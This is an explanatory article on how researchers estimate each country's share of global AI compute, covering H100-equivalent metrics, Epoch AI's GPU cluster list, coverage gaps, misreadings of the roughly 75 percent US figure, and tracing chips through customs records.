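# Published estimates of each country's share of global AI compute, 2018 to 2026

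## What a country's share of AI compute measures

A country's share of global AI compute is the fraction of the world's AI computing power that it holds. "Compute" means the amount of arithmetic that the specialized chips used to train and run AI models can do. Most published estimates give the United States about three quarters of the total and put China a distant second. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. Other estimates for China range from about 5 percent to more than 20 percent, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

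### Chips and clusters

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for the matrix arithmetic of AI. Training or running a model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and an AI chip performs a huge number of these multiplications in parallel. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia, which descend from chips for computer graphics. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, Amazon has Trainium, and the Chinese company Huawei has the Ascend. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, about half of them Nvidia's. (Epoch AI is a research group, and many of the country estimates draw on its data.)

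Estimates differ in which hardware they count as AI compute. Pilz and colleagues accept any chip listed in an existing dataset of machine-learning hardware. They require other chips to have low-precision arithmetic, dedicated matrix units, fast memory and a record of having trained a notable model. They hesitated over Sunway OceanLight, a Chinese system with more than 100,000 processors that mostly do the work of ordinary CPUs, but included it. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) leaves out gaming GPUs, though some people use them for AI. A 2022 Chinese index, available in English through CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, is much broader. It puts China at 33 percent of the global total, but it counts general-purpose servers as well as AI servers, so the figure is not a share of AI compute alone.

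A GPU cluster is a large group of AI chips on one campus, connected by a network fast enough to let them work on a single job. Some sources, including Pilz and colleagues, call this an "AI supercomputer". The largest one Pilz and colleagues knew of in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, which had 200,000 Nvidia chips. They used the campus as the boundary because counting each building separately would split up systems that work as one, and a distance limit, such as five miles, would require exact locations, which researchers don't have for most clusters.

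### Peak speed, precision and the H100-equivalent

Researchers measure a chip's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is one addition or multiplication. They almost always use the manufacturer's advertised peak. Nvidia's H100, the company's flagship chip of 2022 and now the usual standard for comparison, peaks at about 990 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers.

Chips run real workloads at well below their peak speed. Pilz and colleagues assume 40 percent of peak when they calculate how large a cluster a training run needs. If chips everywhere ran at the same percentage of peak, each country's share would be unaffected. But Pilz and colleagues suspect that Chinese-made chips fall further short than others because their software is less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, the programming platform that most AI developers use. If they are right, measuring shares by peak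 speed somewhat overstates China's, at least for the part of its compute that comes from domestic chips.

The "16-bit" above is the precision, the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Using fewer digits makes numbers less exact, as 3.14 is less exact than 3.14159265 for pi, but takes less memory and less work. As a rough rule, halving the precision doubles a chip's speed. One chip therefore has several peak speeds, and a figure in FLOP/s means little without the precision. AI developers trained mostly with 32-bit numbers until the late 2010s, then moved to 16-bit, and have since been moving to 8-bit.

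To compare mixtures of chips, researchers divide their total computing power by that of one H100 and give the result in H100-equivalents (H100e). Pilz et al. warn that the H100e "is not a standardized measurement", and its definition varies between studies. You et al. use peak speeds at 8-bit precision, while Epoch AI, where they work, used 16-bit speeds in 2024. Pilz et al. use both versions in one paper. For their country totals, they take each chip's speed at the lowest precision it supports, down to 8-bit, and divide it by the H100's 8-bit speed. For a table of record-holding clusters, they divide 16-bit speeds by the H100's 16-bit speed.

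The number format used for the comparison changes how much an older chip counts. Google's TPU v3 peaks at 123 trillion operations per second and is no faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. The H100 is faster with 8-bit numbers, peaking at about 1,980 trillion. Dividing by that peak makes a TPU v3 worth 0.062 of an H100, which is the value You and colleagues list. Dividing by the H100's 16-bit peak makes it worth 0.124, twice as much. So a country with many old chips appears to have more compute in 16-bit terms than in 8-bit terms, with the same hardware.

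### The share formula

All the estimates rest on the same arithmetic. For each country, multiply the number of chips of each type by the performance of that type and add up the results. Then divide by the same sum for the whole world:

$$\text{share}_c = \frac{\sum_i n_{c,i}\, p_i}{\sum_k \sum_i n_{k,i}\, p_i}$$

Here $n_{c,i}$ is the number of chips of type $i$ that country $c$ holds, $p_i$ is the performance of one such chip, and $k$ runs over all countries. The share is the same whether $p_i$ is in FLOP/s or in H100e, provided the numerator and denominator use the same numerical precision.

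A country's share of AI compute depends on whether chips or computing power is counted. Suppose the world has two countries, one with 100 H100s and the other with 100 H20s. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to stay within US export controls, which have limited sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. An H20 has about one seventh of the H100's raw computing power. Each country has 50 percent of the chips, but the second country's H20s are equal to only about 14.3 H100 equivalents (H100e), so it has 12.5 percent of the computing power (14.3 out of 114.3).

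*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese buyers legally acquired about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent in computing power to only about 224,000 H100s.

The second country's 12.5 percent share is roughly right for training large models, but it is probably too low for inference, which is the running of finished models for users. Inference often depends less on arithmetic than on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, and Nvidia's H20 has plenty of it. Pilz and colleagues note that the H20 performs comparably to the H100 on certain inference workloads, and they recommend judging inference capacity by bandwidth. On such workloads the second country's share would again be near half. ChinaTalk acknowledges this limitation but uses the H100e for lack of a better measure. In November 2026 Epoch AI added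 an Inference Performance Index to its *AI chips* page, and the index also takes account of memory and of communication between chips.

A dataset's coverage is the fraction of all existing AI compute that it records, and no dataset records all of it. Coverage distorts the estimated shares when it differs between countries. If a dataset misses nine tenths of every country's compute, the shares are still correct. But suppose two countries have 800 and 200 units of compute, and a dataset records 15 percent of the first country's and 5 percent of the second's. The recorded amounts are then 120 and 10 units, which gives the second country a share of about 8 percent when its true share is 20 percent.

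### What to count

Before filling in the formula, an estimator has to settle several questions that the phrase "share of AI compute" leaves open.

A country's share of AI compute can be a share of the stock, which is all the compute in place at a date, or of the flow, which is the compute acquired during a period. Two Epoch AI headlines give different doubling times without contradicting each other, because one describes a stock and the other a flow. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* tracks the total capacity available, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* tracks the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

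With growth this fast, recent acquisitions soon make up most of the stock. If the world's stock multiplies by 3.3 in a year, about 70 percent of it at the end of the year is less than a year old (leaving aside chips that owners retire). A country that starts with 10 percent of the stock and acquires 20 percent of the year's new compute finishes at 17 percent. A stock estimate can therefore be out of date within months, and the total flow over several years is close to the stock.

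A country's share also depends on how researchers assign chips to countries. They can assign a chip to the country where it is located (share by location), the home country of the company that owns it (share by owner), or the home country of the company that uses it (share by user). ChinaTalk's count includes a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves Oracle, an American cloud company, and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. If Oracle owns the chips and ByteDance runs its models on them, the cluster counts toward Malaysia's share by location, the United States' share by owner, and China's share by user.

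AI chips are often owned by one company and used by another. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* page, most developers of leading AI models do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that more than 70 percent of the world's AI compute is owned by five American hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest-scale data centers: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. These companies rent much of it out. US export controls generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips abroad that they could not import, so China's share of compute could be larger when measured by who uses the chips than by where they are located.

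Estimates also differ in whether they try to count every AI chip or only those in large clusters. Pilz and colleagues count only clusters with at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading cluster at the time, or about 2,000 H100e in March 2025. Under this rule, a country that spreads its chips over many small sites will get a low share.

Finally, estimators must decide whether to count clusters that aren't running yet. Pilz and colleagues leave planned systems out of their shares. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's cluster data, chart planned capacity through 2030 separately and omit China from that chart because they have so little information on Chinese projects. Shares that combined running and planned clusters would favor the countries that announce the most. Sales data have a milder form of the same problem, since a chip that Nvidia has sold may not yet be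 installed in a data center.

### Why nobody can look the number up

No international register of AI chips exists, and the companies that own most of them disclose little. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a company may want to impress investors with its largest cluster but keep rivals from knowing how many others it has. Chinese owners have further reasons to stay silent, because publicity about Chinese supercomputers has led to US sanctions before and some of them may be running smuggled chips. The closest thing to a public list is the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers begun in 1993. Entry is voluntary, systems are ranked by their speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which AI hardly uses, and Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022.

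Sellers are only slightly more open. Nvidia has given some totals for its recent generations of chips. For most other chips, You and colleagues have to work from revenue, reported prices and outside analysts' estimates. Cloud companies presumably know a good deal about who rents from them, but when ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers what percentage of their compute serves firms headquartered in China, none would answer. Some analysts, such as SemiAnalysis, sell access to their own databases, usually without revealing their sources or methods.

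China's government publishes a national total. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, gave it as 1.88 million PFLOPS at 16-bit precision at the end of March 2026, or 1,880 EFLOPS, the usual unit in Chinese official figures. One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second. China also has a national platform for monitoring computing resources and directing work to them, which most countries lack. But a national total is only the numerator of a country's share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes public data on the denominator, the world total, as often "fragmented and incomplete", and researchers have to estimate it too.

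## Counting known GPU clusters

The most quoted country shares, 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China, come from a list of individual clusters. Pilz and colleagues, from Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, recorded the chips, speed and location of every large GPU cluster they could find in public sources. They then added up the speeds by the country where each cluster is located. The paper came out in April 2025, and Epoch AI maintained the list afterwards under the name GPU Clusters.

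### How they found the clusters

The researchers began with a script that searched Google for terms such as "AI supercomputer", "GPU cluster" and "H100 cluster" in every 12-day window from January 2019 to March 2025, keeping the top 10 to 30 results each time. Other searches targeted individual countries and years, and together the searches found more than 20,000 web pages. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to extract the name and chip count of any cluster on each page. After merging duplicates, they had about 2,500 candidates, which they checked by hand.

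Other data came from existing lists, including the Top500, which gives the number of accelerator cores in a system but often not the number of chips. Each chip model has a fixed number of cores, so dividing the system's total by the number of cores per chip gives the chip count.

For China and Hong Kong, two analysts who read Chinese ran separate searches. Pilz and colleagues keep the details of these searches private because some Chinese web pages had lost information or begun to carry malware after public reports cited them. In the public version of the list, Epoch AI also hides the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their figures to one significant digit, so a cluster of 1.5 units appears as 2. Outsiders can therefore only approximate China's total and can't check individual entries.

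A cluster qualifies if it is at least 1 percent as large as the leading cluster on the day it starts running, so the threshold rises as the leader grows. The threshold was below 1,000 H100e until August 2024 and doubled after that as xAI expanded Colossus. In later documentation, Epoch AI fixes it at 1,000 H100s for clusters built after 2024. Clusters stay in the count once they qualify, so the total includes machines from 2019 that would be far too small to qualify today. Pilz and colleagues expect that the vast majority of AI chips are in clusters large enough to qualify. If so, the list misses far fewer chips because of the threshold than because of secrecy.

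### From 825 entries to 470

The full list had 825 entries, and the researchers removed 355 of them before adding anything up.

| Reason for removal | Entries |
|---|---|
| Below the 1 percent threshold | 85 |
| Outside the definition for another reason, such as unsuitable chips | 14 |
| Possible duplicate of another entry | 92 |
| Perhaps spread over several campuses | 36 |
| Existence doubtful | 15 |
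| Planned, and not yet running in March 2025 | 113 |
| **Remaining** | **470** |

When an owner expands a cluster, the list gets a second entry for the larger version, which replaces the first in the totals from the day the larger version starts running. Colossus, for example, has one entry for its first 100,000 chips and another for all 200,000. Adding both would count the first 100,000 chips twice and give xAI a total of 300,000.

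Most of these rules are sensible, but the single-campus rule is harder to defend for a national total, where it makes no difference which campus a chip is on. The paper is mainly about how fast the largest clusters grow, and for that question chips spread over several sites should not count as one cluster. Pilz and colleagues left out 30,000 H20s that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek probably owns, because they were unsure whether the chips were all in one place. At a seventh of an H100 each, those would have added a little over 4,000 H100e, or 4 percent, to China's total. The count omits some American chips for the same reason. Amazon announced clusters of 20,000 H100s in 2023 without saying whether each was on a single campus.

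### Two units, two ratios

In March 2025 the remaining clusters added up as follows. The last column divides the first by the second.

| | 16-bit FLOP/s | H100e | 16-bit FLOP/s per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.1 × 10²⁰ | 850,000 | 1.07 × 10¹⁵ |
| China | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 110,000 | 1.73 × 10¹⁵ |
| European Union | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ | 50,000 | 1.12 × 10¹⁵ |

The American lead over China is 4.8 to 1 in the first column and 7.7 to 1 in the second, for the same clusters on the same date. (The text of the paper gives "almost 9 times", which fits neither column. Even the most favorable rounding, 855,000 over 105,000, yields only 8.1.)

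The cause is the H100e that Pilz and colleagues use for country totals, which sets a cluster's highest speed at any precision down to 8-bit against the H100's 8-bit speed:

$$\text{H100e} = \frac{\max(s_{32},\, s_{16},\, s_{8})}{1.98 \times 10^{15}}$$

If a cluster has no recorded 8-bit speed, the numerator uses its 16-bit speed. Like the TPU v3, the cluster then counts as half as many H100e as a cluster of H100s with the same 16-bit performance.

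The table can be used to estimate the fraction $f$ of a country's 16-bit performance $F$ that doubles at 8-bit, because its H100e total is $F(1+f)$ divided by 1.98 × 10¹⁵. Solving for $f$ gives about 85 percent for the United States, 77 percent for the European Union and 15 percent for China. Because the inputs are rounded, China's figure could be anywhere from 7 to 23 percent, but rounding can't explain the large gap between China and the other two.

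Two entries in Epoch AI's table show the effect. Colossus runs at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in 16-bit and counts as 200,000 H100e. An anonymized Chinese system, still at the planning stage, has the same 16-bit speed but no 8-bit figure, and counts as 100,000 H100e.

Some of the Chinese clusters may have chips that run no faster with 8-bit numbers, while others may just lack a recorded 8-bit speed. According to Epoch AI, 92 percent of the records it uses for analysis have a 16-bit speed, but only 49 percent have an 8-bit speed. Chinese announcements often give a total speed without naming the chip or the precision, so readers can't calculate an 8-bit speed from them. A missing 8-bit speed lowers the H100e total as a slow chip would, and because the Chinese entries are anonymous, readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from each cause.

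The 4.8 to 1 ratio is therefore the safer of the two. It is measured in 16-bit FLOP/s, the unit Pilz and colleagues used to calculate the headline shares. Switching to H100e would lower China's share of the combined total for the United States, China and the European Union from 16 percent to 11 percent.

### What the list misses

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their list covers 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power. One of their checks compares the list with public estimates of how many chips each company has made. By that measure, the list includes about 1.2 million of 9.6 to 13.1 million chips. Coverage is best for the chips that Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers, with 20 to 37 percent of Nvidia's H100s and 18 percent of AMD's MI300Xs. The list includes under 4 percent of Google's TPUs (95,000 of more than 4 million), because Google keeps them in its own data centers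 and has little reason to publicize them. It also includes very few of the chips that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design for themselves.

It also has hardly any of the chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, the H20, H800 and A800. The paper puts coverage of these at about 2 percent, but the figures in its table work out to 0.2 percent (2,000 chips out of at least 1.2 million). Adding back DeepSeek's 30,000 H20s would bring coverage to almost 3 percent.

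The missing TPUs lower the American share, and the missing H20s and H800s lower the Chinese share. Governments also publish far more about their machines than companies do, which probably inflates the shares of places where public supercomputers make up much of the total, such as Europe and Japan.

A second check, by company, suggests that the list covers Chinese companies less completely than American ones. The list includes 43 percent of Meta's H100s and 14 to 25 percent of Microsoft's, but none of Apple's. Across the six American companies in the comparison, it includes 332,000 of roughly 1.55 to 1.93 million Nvidia chips, or 17 to 21 percent. For the two Chinese companies, ByteDance and Tencent, it includes 8,000 of 540,000, or 1.5 percent. If those rates held for both countries as a whole, the list's figure for China's share would be several times too low.

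### Does the check against Chinese totals work?

Pilz and colleagues have an answer to this. Many of their Chinese entries consist of a reported speed with no chip type, so those clusters are in the total but don't show up in any comparison of chip counts. To measure coverage in China properly, they compare speeds instead. The market research firm IDC has published yearly totals for all 16-bit computing power in China, and the list can be set against them (in EFLOPS, at the end of each year):

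| Year | Clusters on the list | IDC's total for China | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.5 | 75 | 14% |
| 2021 | 18.8 | 155 | 12% |
| 2022 | 34.6 | 260 | 13% |
| 2023 | 41.8 | 417 | 10% |
| 2024 | 146 | 725 | 20% |

The paper concludes that the list covers 10 to 20 percent of Chinese compute and a similar share of US compute, so the country shares are "likely robust".

The table rules out the worst case, that China is almost absent from the list. IDC's total probably includes some computing that would not qualify as a large AI cluster, so the list's real coverage may be a bit higher than the last column shows. But the check is only weak support for a share of 15 percent in particular.

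The list's coverage of China doubled in 2024. The Chinese clusters on it became 3.5 times as powerful that year, while IDC's total for the country grew only 1.7-fold, so about half of the recorded growth (in multiplicative terms) came from the list capturing a larger fraction of the country's compute.

The United States also has no equivalent check, because the researchers found no reliable national total. They instead have a count of Nvidia chips by company, which leaves out TPUs, and the list mostly misses TPUs too. The claim of similar coverage is therefore based on speeds in one country and chip counts in the other.

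If coverage is between 10 and 20 percent in both the United States and China, their relative shares of compute remain uncertain. Dividing each country's recorded total by its coverage gives an estimate of its true total. If coverage were equal, China would have 17 percent of the two countries' combined compute. It would have 9 percent if coverage were 10 percent in the United States and 20 percent in China, and 29 percent if those rates were reversed.

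Epoch AI later gave single figures for coverage, about 15 percent for major American companies and about 20 percent for China. If accurate, these would lower China's share of the combined total from 17 to about 14 percent. Epoch AI warns on the same page that any country's true share "could easily differ by 5 or more percentage points". Judging by the arithmetic above, that is a fair description for China, and perhaps slightly generous. Nobody has assessed coverage for other countries.

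### What one more cluster would do

The list records so few clusters that a single entry can greatly affect the totals. Colossus, at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, makes up more than a fifth of the American total and about a sixth of the list's total compute.

If 9.1 × 10²⁰ is 75 percent of the recorded total, the whole is about 12.1 × 10²⁰. Suppose the researchers had found one more cluster the size of Colossus. In the United States, it would have raised the American share from 75 to about 79 percent:

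$$\frac{9.1 + 2}{12.1 + 2} \approx 0.79$$

If the extra cluster had been in China, it would have raised the Chinese share from 15 to about 27 percent and cut the American share to 65 percent. The effect is so uneven because the cluster would more than double China's recorded total but add only 22 percent to the American total.

At 10 to 20 percent coverage, the list omits four to nine times as much compute as it includes, equivalent to about 24 to 54 machines like Colossus. Most of that is probably American and spread over many sites, and adding it would leave the shares roughly unchanged. Still, the anonymized Chinese system mentioned above is this large. The totals exclude it because it is only planned, Epoch AI rates it unlikely, and it may not be a single cluster.

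The same table lists a public Chinese system with about 200,000 chips as running since around December 2023. It passed all the filters, but the country shares exclude it because they use only clusters with a known 16-bit speed, and the table gives no speed for it. Its power capacity is 80 megawatts, compared with 280 to 300 for Colossus, which has the same number of chips, so its chips are presumably much weaker than H100s. If they averaged a tenth of an H100's speed, including the system would raise China's share by about one and a half percentage points.

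This sensitivity was greater in earlier years, when the list was shorter. It is one reason Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether China's recorded share of about 40 percent at the start of 2022 was real.

### Who has reused the figure

Since 2025, government reports, investment notes and think tank papers have repeated the three-quarters figure, sometimes changing its meaning. *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag 2025), a note by a US Federal Reserve economist, gives 74 percent for the United States, 14 percent for China and 4.8 percent for the European Union. Haag describes the United States as "controlling" its share, although the data show only where the clusters are. Below the chart, Haag mentions the 10 to 20 percent coverage. In an appendix, Haag calls the indicators of China's high-end compute unreliable and adds that smuggled chips may lead to underestimates.

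In January 2026 the White House's economic advisers cited a US share of about 74 percent of "the world's AI compute capacity", according to Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026). The asset manager Payden & Rygel, in Financial Investigator's *Share of global AI compute by country* (2025), gives 72 percent for the United States and 16 percent for China. It probably relied on the same dataset, since it also repeats the finding of Pilz and colleagues that private companies' share of AI compute rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent. *The AI Weekly* (2026), from the Japanese bank MUFG, gives a similar figure of about 70 percent, but for the share of the most compute-intensive language models that come from American developers.

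In June 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) was still using the figure, which it dated to May 2025, to say that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were on American soil. The figure is the US share of the clusters' combined speed, and China has more entries. The figure's age matters more, because if the world's stock of AI compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, nearly three-quarters of what existed in June 2026 was added after the figure was calculated.

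Another group at the Federal Reserve, de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026), say in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* that they summed the 16-bit speeds of all systems in Epoch AI's database. They warn that the Chinese numbers are lower bounds. Their monthly totals for July 2025, in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data*, are 1,401 EFLOPS for the United States and 359 for China, or 69 and 18 percent of the world total. For December 2024, they have China at 349 EFLOPS, or 23 percent, while Pilz and colleagues have it at 146 EFLOPS.

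The likely explanation is that the Federal Reserve's sums keep entries that the original filters remove. For example, the American total rose by 198 EFLOPS in February 2025, when the expanded Colossus started running. That is the speed of all 200,000 chips, but the total had already included the first 100,000 since September 2024, so it counts half of Colossus twice. China's numbers must include proportionally more such entries, because its total grows by a factor of 2.4. That would fit with the remark by Pilz and colleagues that Chinese reports make it particularly hard to tell whether a system is one cluster or several. China's share of this dataset in mid-2025 can therefore be 14 percent or 18 percent, depending on which entries are included.

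### The ranking with the United Arab Emirates in second place

TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking from an American data center operator, uses the same dataset but ranks countries in a very different order. The United States is first with 39.7 million H100e. The United Arab Emirates is second with 23.1 million, followed by Saudi Arabia with 7.2 million, South Korea with 5.1 million, France with 2.4 million and India with 1.2 million. China is seventh with 400,000.

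These can't be totals for clusters that exist. The Emirates' figure is 27 times what Pilz and colleagues found running in the whole United States in March 2025. Epoch AI's table shows where it comes from. It has four large Emirati entries, all marked as planned:

| Planned site | H100e |
|---|---|
| UAE–US campus in Abu Dhabi, full 5 gigawatts (2030) | 20 million |
| Stargate UAE, phase 2, 1 gigawatt (2029) | 2.5 million |
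| Stargate UAE, phase 1, 200 megawatts (2026) | 250,000 |
| G42 and Microsoft, 100 megawatts | 55,000 |

Together they make up nearly all of the 23.1 million. Even as a forecast, the sum is too high because the first three entries overlap. Stargate UAE is part of the 5-gigawatt campus, and Stargate UAE's first phase is part of its second. TRG Datacenters credits the country with 6,400 megawatts of power, which is about the total of all the phases counted as separate sites. It also lists about 188,000 chips for the country, each of which would have to equal more than 120 H100s to reach 23.1 million. The entry for the full campus has no chip count, and the speed given in the table is "a very rough estimate" based on the planned power supply and the completion year.

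Counting planned sites also explains the other surprises in the ranking. South Korea's position depends on a single planned 3-gigawatt project, and the totals for Saudi Arabia, France and India also consist almost entirely of planned sites. Half of the American total is a rumored Meta campus that Epoch AI rates as unlikely. China has the most entries of any country, 230 to the United States' 187, but ranks seventh because so few of its plans have been published with a computing speed.

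### The last published shares

Epoch AI no longer maintains the dataset. It labels the dataset "deprecated" on its current page and refers readers to a newer database of AI data centers. The version in *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) was updated on September 6, 2025.

The last breakdown by country, which Epoch AI calculated from 417 clusters and dates to May 2025, is:

| | Share of recorded 16-bit performance |
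|---|---|
| United States | 74.5% |
| China | 14.1% |
| European Union | 4.8% |
| Norway | 1.8% |
| Japan | 1.4% |
| All others | 3.5% |

The text on the same page still rounds China's share to 15 percent, which is why both 14 and 15 percent are cited. The small shares are the least certain. Norway ranks fourth, ahead of Japan, but would need only about 22,000 H100s to do so, and a single site could easily hold that many.

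The page reports the 27 EU members together, so it gives no separate figure for Germany. The United Kingdom is included in the last row, and its share is below Japan's 1.4 percent. TRG Datacenters lists 120,000 H100e for the United Kingdom, but nearly all of them are at one planned site in Loughton, near London. Without that site, the total is at most about 11,000.

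## Tracing chips through customs records

Lists like the one Pilz and colleagues compiled include a GPU cluster only if someone has published information about it. But most AI chips cross at least one border on the way to their owner, and customs offices record the crossing. In October 2026, Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI used these records to build the AI Chip Imports explorer, a public database of where the world's AI chips have gone. The main result, reported in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is that since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18 percent for all other countries.

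These shares are by location and come from adding up several years of chip shipments. The totals leave out chips bought before 2022, but this makes little difference because, if the world's stock of AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year, the stock at the start of 2022 was about half a percent of the stock in mid-2026.

### Why the trail starts in Taiwan

An AI chip is assembled from several smaller parts. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the processor dies for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. TSMC then uses an advanced packaging process called CoWoS to mount the dies on one base next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which produces a working AI chip.

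Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), this lets Epoch AI trace them. Almost all of the chips must be exported to reach data centers elsewhere, so Taiwan's export records cover nearly all of the supply outside China. That supply makes up most of the global total, which the cluster list lacks. The exceptions are chips that stay in Taiwan and chips that Chinese companies make and package in China. Tracing chips this way will get harder as advanced packaging plants open in other countries.

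*How Does Semiconductor Trade Work*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes some odd results in ordinary chip trade statistics. In 2023 the United States imported $4 billion of chips from China and exported more than $11 billion to it, counting Hong Kong. It also had a surplus with South Korea, one of the world's largest chip producers. This is partly because Asian factories build chips into phones and computers, which American customs then records as phones and computers. AI chips are hard to trace for the same reason, since many of them enter the United States inside servers.

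### Customs codes are too broad

Customs offices classify goods with the Harmonized System, a list of codes whose first six digits are the same in nearly every country. It has no code for AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia declares its servers under 8471.50. Nvidia declares accelerators and graphics cards as computer parts, under 8473.30. Both codes also cover a lot of ordinary equipment, and Tom's Hardware warns that they alone can't distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops.

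The choice of code can reverse the ranking of countries. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data website OEC, uses a third code, 8542.31, as a proxy for AI chips. The code covers processors and controllers of every kind, and world imports under it came to $304 billion in 2023. Hong Kong took 20.2 percent of them and the United States 4.9 percent. Neither figure reflects the country's share of AI compute, because Hong Kong re-exports most of what it imports, and the code excludes chips that arrive in the United States already built into servers. OEC uses a separate code for servers, 8471.80, but Nvidia uses a different one.

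The totals also have to exclude ordinary equipment. The Federal Reserve's monthly series of world AI-related imports starts at about $24 billion in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT was released, and very little of that can have been AI chips. One remedy is to treat the level before the boom as a baseline and count only the rise above it. Another is to use the quantities or weights that many customs offices record with the value, since an AI server costs far more per kilogram than an office computer. Both methods will still include some ordinary trade and miss some AI chips.

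### Following servers through Mexico

The first country a chip reaches is often just where a factory puts it into a server. Mexico is the clearest case. It imported $28.4 billion of computer servers from Taiwan in the first half of 2026, compared with $15.1 billion in all of 2025 (S&P Global, 2026). Hardly any of these servers are for Mexican data centers. *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*, a Mexico News Daily article based on a report by the bank Banamex, puts Mexico's share of American server imports in the same half-year at 34.5 percent, Taiwan's at 36 percent, and China's at 2 percent.

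An estimate that stopped at the first border would turn Mexico into one of the world's leading AI powers and take a large part of the American share away. Adding up every country's imports would be no better, because a chip that goes from Taiwan to Mexico to Texas would count twice. The solution is to subtract what each country sends on. In the notation of the share formula, the number of chips of type $i$ that country $c$ holds is

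$$n_{c,i} = m_{c,i} - x_{c,i} + d_{c,i}$$

where $m$ is the number imported, $x$ the number exported and $d$ the number made at home, all over the same period. For the United States the middle term matters too, since American companies also assemble servers and sell them abroad.

The subtraction has to be in chips, and customs records are mostly in dollars. Suppose a Mexican factory imports 1,000 AI chips at $30,000 each, builds them into 125 servers with eight chips apiece, and exports the servers at $320,000 each. (The prices are illustrative.)

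| | Enters Mexico | Leaves Mexico | Remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | $30 million | $40 million | −$10 million |
| AI chips | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

When trade is measured in dollars, Mexico appears to have exported more AI chips than it had, because the value of the servers also includes processors, memory, cooling equipment and the factory's margin. The discrepancy disappears when the chips themselves are counted.

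### From dollars to chips to compute

To convert a dollar figure into chips, a researcher divides it by the price per chip, using a higher price for chips inside servers than for loose chips. If the true price is 20 percent higher than assumed, the estimate is 20 percent too high. This error cancels out of the countries' shares when it is the same percentage for every country, but not when countries buy different chip models.

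China does buy different models, because of export controls. In the earlier example, one imaginary country has 100 H100s and the other has 100 H20s. If an H20 costs a third as much as an H100, the second country has 50 percent of the chips, 25 percent of their value and about 13 percent of the computing power. Converting import values into compute at one worldwide rate would give it nearly double its actual share of computing power. The conversion therefore needs some evidence of which models were imported, which a six-digit customs code doesn't provide. The date and destination help, since US rules have determined which Nvidia models a Chinese buyer could legally import at any given time, but they help much less with illegal shipments.

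Trade records provide an outside check on the world total. The chips found in them should roughly match the sales that You and colleagues estimate for Nvidia, Google and the other designers. A match would show that the total is about right, but it wouldn't reveal chips credited to the wrong country.

### Adding China's own chips

A Huawei chip that goes from a Chinese factory to a Chinese data center never appears in a customs record, so the explorer adds domestic production data to the trade data. Researchers must work out that production from other evidence, without the customs records that support the rest of the estimate.

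Even a large error here would change China's share only a little. In a forecast published in September, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The world total is larger than Nvidia's output, so Huawei's chips would add less than 4 percentage points to China's share of the year's new compute. If Huawei's true output were 50 percent above the forecast's upper limit, China's share would rise by at most about another 2 points. Chips from other Chinese designers would add to these figures.

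### What the shares look like

The customs figures can be set beside the last shares from the cluster list, which describe May 2025.

| | Customs records, compute acquired since 2022 | Cluster list, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 74.5% |
| China | about 10% | 14.1% |
| All others | about 18% | 11.4% |

The two methods have very different weaknesses, because customs records cover the chips in secret data centers, which the list misses, while the list may include clusters of smuggled chips, which customs records may miss. Their agreement that the United States has about three quarters of the total is therefore better evidence for the figure than all the reports that have repeated the list. They agree less closely on China and least on the rest of the world, where the customs share is more than 1.5 times the list's share. Either the list has missed many sites outside the two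 leading countries, or some of the chips that customs records place there have since been moved elsewhere.

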